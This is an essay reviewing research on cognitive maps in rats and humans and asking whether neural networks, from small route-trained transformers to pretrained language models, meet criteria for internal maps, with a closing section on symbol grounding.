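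Textbooks often present Tolman's 1948 article as the start of modern cognitive psychology. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the article in light of later psychology badly distorts it.

The shortcut has proved hard to reproduce. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred the paths next to the old runway, and in 26% they had no preference.

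A rat that takes the shortcut may not need a map. The only lamp in Tolman's room stood behind the food, so the rats could have headed for the light. But in later experiments rats hardly ever did so, although people in virtual versions of the maze did.

Path integration is another possible explanation. An animal that adds up its movements on the way to the food ends up with a single arrow from start to finish. If it walks three metres east, four north and three west, the arrow points four metres north, and the animal can follow it without knowing where anything else is. Four blind rats in one study took the shortcut often, which fits this explanation. But small errors in the arrow should also lead rats to the paths on either side of the shortcut, and Tolman's rats chose those less often than chance. Duvelle and Grieves leave the original result unexplained.

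In 1996, the biologist Andrew Bennett drew the stronger conclusion from such alternatives that the concept of a cognitive map was no longer useful, according to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*. The failed replications support this less than they seem to, because a rat in a maze that has suddenly changed may explore or become anxious rather than take the shortcut. In one virtual version of the maze, three groups of people differed in how often they took the shortcut, even though all three could point to the goal.

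### Neurons that fire in particular places

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) gave the idea of a map a physical basis in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. They recorded from 76 neurons in 23 rats. Eight fired only or mostly when the rat was on a certain part of a small platform and facing a certain way. The clearest example also required a hand to be holding the rat, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. From this limited evidence, they proposed that the hippocampus contains a map that lets a rat reach a place from wherever it is. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells.

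O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book of the previous year, set out what a cognitive map would have to contain. Their main distinction is between egocentric and allocentric representations, which they illustrate with two balls on a billiard table. The red ball is to the left of the blue one from one side of the table and to the right from the other, though neither ball has moved. An egocentric representation records left and right from the observer's position, while an allocentric one records positions relative to the table. O'Keefe and Nadel reserve the word "map" for allocentric representations.

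Their map is a set of places connected by distances and directions, which the animal works out from its own movements as it explores. The animal can then use any available route, head for places it cannot see, and recognise a place even if one landmark is missing. They contrast this with two simpler strategies: approaching a cue ("go to the light") and making a fixed movement ("turn right 90° at the corner"). Either can get an animal to its food, so successful navigation alone does not show that it has a map.

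Researchers later found other cells with spatial firing patterns. Head-direction cells fire when the animal's head points a certain way, wherever the animal is, and border cells fire near the edges of an enclosure. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) described grid cells in a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places, which together form a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The spacing between these places ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells but varied by only about three centimetres within one cell's pattern. Neighbouring cells had patterns with the same spacing and orientation but shifted positions, so a few cells together covered the whole floor.

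Hafting and colleagues then tested what the pattern depends on. When they moved a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the patterns of all 24 cells they recorded turned with it. In total darkness, the triangles shifted slightly but kept their spacing. The landmarks therefore only align the pattern, and Hafting and colleagues suggested that path integration creates it. The animal would still need landmarks to correct errors, which accumulate with distance. If each step adds an independent error of five centimetres in each direction, the typical error in each direction after 100 steps is 5 × √100 = 50 centimetres, which is more than the spacing of the finest grids.

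### Maps of sounds and people

In *What is a cognitive map?* (2018), Behrens and colleagues extended the idea beyond physical space, describing a cognitive map as knowledge organised so that an animal or person can use it flexibly. This requires separating structure from content. For example, walking one block north, east, south and west on any square street grid brings you back to the start. If you know this, you can predict where the last turn leads in a city you have never visited, whatever shops are on the corners. In 2020 Whittington and colleagues built a network on this principle, the Tolman–Eichenbaum machine. One part of it tracks position within a structure, and another connects each position to what is there.

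Some brain recordings support this broader view. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch, then released it at a target pitch. Cells that fire at particular places in a room also fired at particular pitches. In another study, people learned how competent and popular fictional characters were. When they compared the characters, brain scans showed a six-fold pattern like the one that grid cells would produce on a plane with those two qualities as its axes. The scans measure the combined activity of many neurons, so this is less direct evidence than Hafting and colleagues' recordings.

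### Do people have maps?

The psychologist William Warren has argued that human spatial knowledge resembles a labelled graph more than a metric map. In such a graph, known paths connect places, and each path is labelled with a rough distance and direction. Suppose the station is three kilometres east of your home and the school is four kilometres north of the station. On a flat map, the school must be five kilometres from your home, because 3² + 4² = 5². In a labelled graph, the direct path from home to school might be labelled "seven kilometres", because the distances don't have to be consistent with each other.

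Someone with such a graph could plan detours and take approximate shortcuts by adding up its labels. If Warren is right, people navigate well with knowledge that would fail a strict test for a map. In that case, a network that gives inconsistent distances could still encode as much about a town as many of its residents know.

### Six tests for a network

We can turn these ideas into tests for a neural network. Each one addresses a simpler explanation for apparently map-like behaviour.

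| Criterion | Test in a network | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from route and viewpoint | Reach the same place by different routes, or describe it from different sides, and check that a probe trained on one version works on the others | Memory of one route or view |
| Metric structure | Ask for distances and directions between places that never appeared together, and check that the answers fit on one map | A list of neighbours |
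| New shortcuts and detours | Leave some connections out of training, or block a familiar one, and ask for the best route | Stored routes |
| Updating by movement | Give a series of moves with no landmarks and ask where they end | Looking up named places |
| Reuse with new content | Put new names in a familiar layout and ask about a connection not yet shown | Facts about particular places |
| Causal use | Move one place within the activations and check that all answers about it change to match | Information the network does not use |

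For the first test, researchers can also erase the record of earlier moves from the activations and check whether the network can still identify its position. If it can, it has stored the position and no longer depends on the route. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) ran this test on small networks in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*.

A test of metric structure has to do more than count steps. On a square grid, a corner two blocks east of the starting point and a corner one block east and one block north are both two steps away, but their straight-line distances are 2 and √2 (about 1.41) blocks. A network that gives a distance of two for both may represent only which corners are connected.

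No single test is enough. A network that only adds up its moves would pass the fourth test, and it would also pass the third if it started from the point where it began adding. Starting it somewhere else, with no record of the journey there, would distinguish it from a network that has a map. A labelled graph could pass every test except the second.

Not every test is fair to every network. A language model answers questions about Cairo without moving through the city, so it might have something like an atlas without being able to track its position along a route. For such a model, metric structure and causal use are more relevant than updating by movement.

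### Place cells without navigation

Having units that behave like place cells is not on the list. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) looked for such units in networks built to recognise objects in photographs. The study gave the networks images from a virtual laboratory, with 24 views from each of 289 camera positions. Many units met standard criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and linear probes could predict the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall.

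All this worked even in untrained networks with random parameters, probably because nearby viewpoints produce similar images. A unit that responds to the edge of a cupboard will be active across a patch of neighbouring positions, which looks like the firing field of a place cell when plotted. Barenholtz explains the geographic maps in a similar way, but with shared vocabulary instead of shared views.

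Luo and colleagues then removed the most place-like units and retrained the probe. Its accuracy hardly changed, and removing the same number of random units had much the same effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy more. The researchers concluded that such "cell types" may be a by-product of any sufficiently complex system, and that these units play no special part in representing space.

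The referees' reports, which *eLife* published with the paper, raised several objections. Real head-direction cells fire in much the same way wherever the animal is, and their preferred directions all rotate together when a landmark moves, but the networks' direction units also varied with position, as if they were responding to particular objects in the room. The networks' border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle. No grid cells were reported in the networks, and their spatial units would presumably stop working in the dark. *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration and border information* reports that rats' place cells continue to represent space in darkness, with the help of path integration and information about borders.

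One referee added that predicting a position is not navigation. In a better test, researchers would have a network navigate, then remove its spatial units to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers have manipulated place cells in the brain and observed changes in behaviour, so the evidence for these cells' spatial role does not depend only on where they fire.

Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the networks as a null hypothesis, which researchers should rule out before giving a newly found cell type a special role, and not as a model of the brain. They are persuasive on this narrower point. The referees' objections limit what we can conclude about rats from the study, but they don't make place-like units better evidence of a map in an artificial network. An older model also supports this point. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*,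 Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) obtained similar units from visual input using two general principles, that outputs should change slowly and that few units should be active at once.

Several groups reported units resembling grid cells in networks trained for path integration, which suggested that the task itself gives rise to them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained many such networks for *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) and found that learning path integration did not generally produce grid-like units. The units depended on particular choices by the researchers, such as how they encoded the positions that the network had to predict.

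Supporters of the link to path integration can accept much of this. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) interprets grid cells as a precise code for path integration under biological constraints. If the constraints are essential, a network without them could learn path integration and not develop grid cells.

A unit could become grid-like without adding up movements, from the statistics of places that resemble their neighbours. Karkada and colleagues showed for word counts that when similarity depends only on distance, it produces waves. On a plane, waves of the same length in different directions have equal eigenvalues, so any combination of them is also a solution. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to the triangular pattern of peaks that makes a unit grid-like.

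### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues define a world model without reference to cells or to navigation. Their definition follows information through four stages:

world → input → activations → output

A network contains a world model M if M is a simple description of the world and a simple function g can read M from the network's activations. When g is linear, a successful linear probe establishes this. The definition also includes three conditions that exclude trivial cases.

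| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read M from the input | Structure that the data already contain |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read M from the output | Structure that the task asks for directly |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on M as predicted | Information that the network does not use |

One example of a causal model comes from a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron controls the tone but does not determine the next character, so it is an incomplete model.

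Li and colleagues' definition does not include good performance. They would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it plays perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table. Their definition also leaves out the effects of actions, whereas Pezzulo and colleagues define a world model as hidden states of the environment together with rules for how actions change them. An atlas that only records where cities are could meet the first definition but not the second.

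The condition that a model be learned is hard to apply to geography because it is unclear what counts as the data. When Llama-2 processes the name "Cairo", its input is a few tokens. If those tokens are the data, the network adds a good deal, since Barenholtz's probes did much better on the processed activations than on the input vectors. But Li and colleagues also discuss co-occurrence counts as data. Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors, which come from such statistics, came much closer to Llama-2's score, so this definition leaves much less for the network to have learned. Li and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinates a learned world model.

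### The Othello model

The definition is easier to apply to a board game. In 2022 Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three others studied a network they had trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network learned to predict legal next moves from the lists alone, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its activations.

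At the start, White has discs on D4 and E5 and Black has discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and can play D3, C4, F5 or E6. Here M is the state of each square: black, white or empty.

The part of M that distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones fails the condition that M be learned. Apart from the four starting squares, a square is occupied exactly when a player has moved there, so a very simple function of the move list can make this distinction. A probe result that shows only this distinction is therefore of no interest.

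Colours are harder because they depend on how several discs line up. If Black opens with D3, the disc on D4 turns black. If White answers with C3, D4 turns white again, because it lies on the diagonal between C3 and White's disc on E5. If White answers with E3 instead, D4 stays black. Adding up a separate contribution from each move will therefore not always give the right colour.

The board representation probably also counts as emergent, because the network outputs only likely moves, which do not reveal the colour of every disc. But the legal moves depend so directly on the board that representing it greatly helps a network predict them. Representing latitude is not as necessary for predicting ordinary text.

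To test whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves, researchers can edit that board in the activations. Suppose they change D4 from white to black before the first move. White now has only E5, so Black's legal moves are F5, E6 and F6. If the network uses the board, its predictions should drop D3 and C4 and add F6. No real game begins with three black discs and one white one, so the network cannot have memorised the answer. The 2022 study made similar edits, and the network's predictions largely followed the edited board.

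Li and colleagues cite two later studies, both from 2023, as evidence that the network also relies on various "brittle heuristics", or local rules that work in most positions and fail in others. An invented example is "after Black plays D3, treat D4 as black". This rule is always right on the first move but can be wrong later, when D3 may trap discs along a different line.

Whether such rules count against a world model depends on what they do. If the network uses them to work out the colours and then chooses its moves from the resulting board, it still has a world model, though an unreliable one, because the definition doesn't limit how a network arrives at M. If other rules produce a prediction directly from the list of moves, editing the board would not change their contribution, and the board would explain only part of the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues accept that many networks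 may combine a world model with heuristics.

Even a perfect representation of the board would not have to be a cognitive map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense. M is a list of 64 labels, and the definition does not require the network to represent D4 as next to D5. The network needs some information about which squares form lines, but it could have a separate rule for each line. The test of reuse with new content could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could rename all 64 squares and show the network some games. A network with a map of the board should only have to work out which name belongs to which square, while one with separate rules would have to relearn the lines one by one.

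## Do language models meet the criteria for a cognitive map?

The six tests are easiest to run on a small network trained on routes, because researchers know the true map and control all of its training data. Nobody can list every sentence about a city like Cairo in a pretrained language model's training data. The clearest results therefore come from networks trained on grid routes or taxi rides, and they depend heavily on which routes were used.

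### Random walks and shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 small, a network with 124 million parameters, on walks around a 4 × 4 grid. A walk is a line of text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", in which two-letter codes name the grid points. Every walk uses new codes, so the network can't memorise where "cd" is and has to work it out from the moves.

The first model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The second learned to plan by reading a walk that visits all 16 points once and then writing a shortest path between two of them. The third was the second model, trained further to plan from random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

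In the random-walk model, a linear probe's R² for a point's coordinates rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.93 in layer 8. If the four values of a coordinate are equally common, their variance is 1.25, so the typical error in layer 8 is √(0.07 × 1.25), or about 0.3 of a step. The probe's directions for the two axes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04.

The more informative experiment used loops. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next point must be "aa", because the four moves form a square. The text has not yet shown that "dd" and "aa" are neighbours. Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the activations of every direction word except the last at the input to a chosen layer, leaving the names of the points intact. When they did this in the early layers, the model almost never completed loops of 4 to 12 steps. When they did it at layer 8 or later, the model completed all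 of them. By layer 8, the model had already moved the information it needed from the direction words into the activations of other tokens.

The same network also uses a shortcut. From layer 2 onwards, it can complete a two-step loop, there and back, without the earlier direction words, and several attention heads in layer 1 attend directly to the point before last. After two or three steps of a walk, the model strongly favours reversing its last move, and its predictions are always correct. Accuracy then drops to 71% at around 11 steps and recovers to over 96% beyond 30. Reversing is always legal and leads to a point whose name the model has seen, so a model that kept to this rule would have stayed at 100%. The dip suggests that the model stops following the rule before it has seen enough of the grid to replace it.

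The two planning models depended on the direction words throughout. Deleting them did less damage in later layers, but performance did not suddenly recover. The second model was perfect on its own task, but it scored 0% when the walk it read had any other length and found 3.6% of straight paths across a 5 × 5 grid. The third did better, averaging 42% on 5 × 5 grids and 17% on 6 × 6 grids. The random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on 5 × 5 grids, but its task is easier because several next steps are often correct.

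Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration as opposed to goal-directed training. But unlike the random-walk model, the planning models were scored during training only on the path they wrote, so they never had to predict a step of the walk they were given. The deletion experiment shows that the random-walk model stores position by layer 8, but nobody moved a point along the probe's two axes to test whether the model uses them to determine its position.

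### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a real street map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride in their data consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

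A common test of a network trained on game moves is whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test is weak, because very different board positions can allow the same next moves. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

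They therefore compared longer continuations. On a square grid, "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, so any route that is legal after one must be legal after the other. Their compression score measures how well a network follows this rule. Their distinction score applies when two rides have reached different situations. Of the continuations that are legal in only one of the two situations, it is the share that the network accepts there and rejects in the other. A network with the true map would score 1 on both.

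| | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe names the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
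| Valid rides, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when one turn in a hundred was replaced with a random legal turn, it failed to complete almost a third of its rides. The random-walk network tolerated far more disruption, but it completed only 51% of rides when three quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

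Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled rides for 6,400 pairs of intersections and added whatever streets the rides required. For the random-walk network, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others. A map drawn from correct rides with random errors added at the same rate was much cleaner. They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

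### A good map and a lost taxi

That comparison rules out random slips but not systematic ones. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a nearly complete street map in the random-walk network's activations. They averaged the activations for each intersection to get a direction for it. By comparing activations with these directions, they identified 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten. A probe also predicted which intersection each legal move leads to, with 89% accuracy for starting points outside its training data.

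To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one move south of its goal, so it should go north. They subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the one for an intersection just west of the goal. If the network uses the edited position, it should now go east. Across 200 such scenes, the network made the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

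The network steers with a separate mechanism, a circular representation of the bearing from the taxi to its goal. Removing this "compass" left more than 99% of moves legal, but only 23% of rides to the most distant goals arrived, down from 94%. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18 degrees of that bearing.

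The implied map looked so bad because many of the activation directions that represent intersections overlap. Some 4,500 of these directions share a small part of the activation space, so when the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the direction for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then makes a turn that would be legal there. The signal was weakest late in a ride when the goal was still far away. This almost never happened in training, where rides typically started nine moves from their goal, but the rides used to produce the implied map started 32 moves away.

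The compression test seems to have measured the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The network's activations identified the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%. These gains show that some of the network's failures occur because it loses track of its position, though many failures remained.

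The 2024 conclusion is better supported for the networks that learned from shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other. These results are consistent with the 91% and 92% in the table, which are averages from a trained probe over all positions in the test rides, whereas the stricter measure counts only intersections that reach 90% accuracy.

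### Teaching the network something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, one close to Marcus's demand that a world model be usable for other purposes. They trained a network further on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then checked how it generalised.

Their simplest world is a line of five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. The researchers give each position a random label, for example "yes" for positions 1 and 4 and "no" for the rest, and train the network on 100 labelled examples. If the network relies on position, it should give the same answer for every route that ends at position 4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute two scores. One measures whether the network treats routes to the same position alike, and the other measures whether it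 treats different positions differently. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network's answers carry no information about position.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, training did not raise the transformer's scores, which were 0.70 and 0.62 with training and 0.71 and 0.84 without it.

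All the networks' top predictions on the line were legal moves, but this is again a weak test, because a network that always predicted "stay" would do as well. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group states by their legal moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and the networks' answers for them were more similar to one another than to the answers for positions 1 and 5. In Othello, when a network trained to write out the board got discs wrong, the legal moves on its board were often still correct.

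A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none of these formulas matched Newton's law of gravitation.

However, a model can group locations by legal moves and still have a map. In Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model, coordinates are clearest in layer 8, but by the last two layers the corners, edges and centre of the grid form separate groups according to the moves they allow. In the taxi network, 91% of intersections are closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves, even though the network can tell nearly all of them apart. This grouping helps because a taxi that confuses two such intersections will usually still make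 a legal turn. Brief further training may pick up the most prominent grouping and miss a finer one.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

None of these networks learned from ordinary text. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Qin, Cohen and Reddy studied 11 pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as kinship, age, company rank or the effects of genes on one another, and the model had to work out others. Three of the 14 settings were spatial (for example, whether a library is east of a museum), but they arranged items along a single line and included no real places.

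Models with more than about ten billion parameters were usually right, and most of them did as well when three-letter nonsense strings replaced the names. To find out how they stored the relations, Qin and colleagues swapped activations between prompts:

1. Run the model on "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and save the activations for every token at every layer.
2. Do the same for "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."
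3. In the first set, replace the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve".
4. Hold the model to this edited set while it answers a question.

After the swap, the model named Alice as Eve's mother. If it had recorded Eve's mother as a tag on Eve, the tag would have moved with her and the model would have named Daisy. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the activations for the second sentence still came from text about Beth. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. When Qin and colleagues asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as we would expect if both names were attached to one role.

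The structure of the family is therefore separate from the names in it. The two parts also combine in a simple way:

activation ≈ name + role

Qin and colleagues put Daisy first in one prompt and last in another. Subtracting one of Daisy's activations from the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the two roles. When they added this difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places. This worked in most settings but was unreliable in those about order. The exceptions they list are the three spatial settings. They suspect that later tokens keep copies of the original roles, which conflict with the edit.

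### Links or coordinates?

A model could store each stated family relation as a link and combine the links when asked a question. Or it could give each person a coordinate while reading, much as an animal tracks its position by path integration. Suppose the coordinate is the generation, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one higher than her mother.

| Prompt | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
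| Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 1 | 2 | granddaughter |
| Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | −1 | 0 | sister |

Qin and colleagues copied the activations for the last "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first. If these activations contain a coordinate, Carol's is now 0 and she should become Alice's sister. If they contain only the link "daughter of Beth", which is the same in both prompts, Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. Across models and settings, she generally remained Alice's granddaughter.

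The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When Qin and colleagues made the opposite swap in Gemma-3-27B, the model gave the answer that coordinates predict to two of three questions about Alice and Carol, but the answer that links predict to the third, even though the edited activations were the same. Llama-3.1-70B produced an exception with the original swap. Some activations evidently contain information about the whole chain, and Qin and colleagues don't know why a model uses it for one question and not another.

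Coordinates also offer little advantage when a description has only two relations, because combining two links is easy. In a description of 20 streets, having each corner's position ready would save a lot of work, so the preference for links may not extend to longer descriptions.

Another edit by Qin and colleagues made Gemma-3-27B give contradictory answers about a family. Later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones through pairs of vectors called keys and values, and about 1% of these were enough for the model to match names with roles. When they replaced some of the values for "Alice" with those for "Daisy", the model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. Moving a town on a map changes both its direction from every other town and their directions from it, but this edit changed the mother-daughter relation in only one direction.

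Pretrained models also have trouble recognising that two descriptions are equivalent. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ben is in seat 2 and Cal in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete description, but scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike. The best score was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5. All eight models are now old, and the taxi network shows that a low score can have causes other than a missing representation.

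### The criteria one by one

In this table, "partly met" means that some results or models support the criterion and others don't. "Untested" means that the experiments on that kind of knowledge did not address the criterion directly.

| Criterion | Geographic knowledge in pretrained models | Layouts or relations given in a prompt | Small models trained on routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from route and viewpoint | Untested | Partly met | Met after random walks, not met after shortest paths |
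| Metric structure | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| New shortcuts and detours | Untested | Partly met | Partly met after random walks, not met after shortest paths |
| Updating by movement | Untested | Partly met | Met |
| Reuse with new content | Untested | Met | Met |
| Causal use | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

For geographic knowledge, the rating for metric structure is based on probes' rough estimates of the positions of countries left out of the probes' training data. The criterion of causal use is only partly met because edits to one property also changed others, and nobody has tested whether changing a place's position in the model also changes the distances and directions the model gives for it.

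The evidence on maps that models form from a prompt comes from a wide range of tasks. Probes for an object's position still worked when the wording changed but mostly failed when the format of a grid changed. They also recovered, though weakly, the relative position of objects that no sentence mentioned together. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that models represent links between objects more than coordinates. Working out an unstated relation is similar to taking a shortcut, but these experiments didn't test detours by blocking a familiar route. Models met the reuse criterion most clearly, since the larger ones handled nonsense names as easily as real ones. This success may be limited to short descriptions, because models that had formed a grid from a long random walk could rarely apply it to a new task.

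Among the small models, the grid network passed the reuse test as described earlier, by closing loops among points with new names. The taxi networks were trained on only one city. The teleportation result shows that the random-walk network uses its position, and the compass result shows that it uses a direction in space. A probe can also read latitude and longitude almost perfectly from its representations of intersections, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses those coordinates.

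### Which tests can tell a map from a shortcut?

The criteria of reuse with new content and updating by movement don't distinguish the two. Models that store relations as links meet the first criterion. The planning models on the grid appear to meet the second by adding up moves in every layer, without ever storing a position that no longer depends on those moves. Producing legal next moves and having a decodable position are not among the six criteria, and they distinguish the two even less, since all three taxi networks did well on both.

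Deleting the record of past moves is a more useful test, because it separated the grid models that store their position from those that keep recomputing it. But a network could pass this test by storing its position as a label that carries no information about distance.

Coping with detours is more informative than failing at them. The random-walk taxi reached its goal 97% of the time after half its turns had been changed at random, which a network that had only memorised routes would not do. Failure is harder to interpret, as it was with the rats in Tolman's maze. A taxi that makes an illegal turn may have an accurate map but have lost its position on it, and Beckmann and colleagues could tell whether this had happened only by looking inside the network.

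Metric structure is the most important criterion for telling a map from a set of links, because a labelled graph does not meet it. It needs to be combined with causal use, which takes more than one answer to test. If Qin and colleagues had asked only who Beth's mother was, their edit would have looked like a consistent change to the family tree. The experiment that moves a town ten degrees north would test both criteria by asking for the town's distances and directions to several cities.

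### A system with no location

Most of these criteria come from research on moving animals, so movement and detours may be unfair tests of a language model. People can also learn the distances and directions in O'Keefe and Nadel's maps without moving through a place, as readers of Tolkien's novels did for Middle-earth.

Without the requirement of movement, though, the remaining criteria are easier to satisfy. A spreadsheet of coordinates with a formula for distance would have metric structure, new towns could be added to it, and editing a town's row would change every answer about that town. It would be an atlas, not a world model in Pezzulo and colleagues' sense. This distinction matters little for the dispute about Llama-2, because finding that a language model had learned an atlas from text and used it to answer questions would settle most of the disagreement between Gurnee and Tegmark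 and their critics.

The objection also applies only to the first column of the table, where the tests of movement and detours are marked as untested, not as failed. The taxi and grid networks have a current position, which their input specifies. A prompt that describes someone walking two blocks north and one east also provides a position to track, even if it isn't the model's own, so poor results on such prompts count against the model.

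## Does an internal map show that place names are grounded?

Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded" representations, a phrase that Barenholtz quotes. A symbol is grounded if it is connected to the thing it stands for, as "Cairo" in a traveller's diary is connected to the city. A probe can read Cairo's approximate latitude from Llama-2's activations, but that doesn't show that "Cairo" in Llama-2's output is about the city, because the word might have that meaning only for the people who read it.

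Gurnee and Tegmark did not set out an argument for grounding. One that starts from their maps would need two premises:

1. The model's representations of places stand in the same relations to one another as the places do.
2. Having the same structure as a set of things is enough for representations to refer to those things, or at least goes part of the way.

The conclusion would be that the model's place names are at least partly grounded. Probe studies provide evidence mainly about the first premise, while most of the philosophical objections are to the second.

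### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more unknown words. This would be difficult for someone learning a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language.

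Harnad's solution starts with the senses. Seeing many horses leaves a person with copies of their shapes, which are enough to tell one horse from another. The person then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. Once enough words are grounded this way, people can learn others from definitions. Someone who has seen inlets and cliffs, for example, can learn "fjord" from a sentence. Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might learn the sensory categories. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text has no sensory input from which to learn them.

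Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in 2020. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells their thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult.

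Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this last claim because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the castaways may never notice the change, and the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own.

Suppose the castaways in the story also often mention bays and hills, and the octopus works out from their messages which ones are close together. It would then have a rough layout of islands it has never seen, much as Llama-2 has a rough layout of the world. The argument from structure implies that the octopus's word for a bay now refers to the bay, while Bender and Koller's argument implies that the octopus has only found another pattern in the signals.

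### Five meanings of "grounded"

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "grounding." Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds, and the probe results bear differently on each.

| Kind | What it connects "Cairo" to | What probes on place names show |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The city | Activations carry information about where the city is, but this may not be enough for reference |
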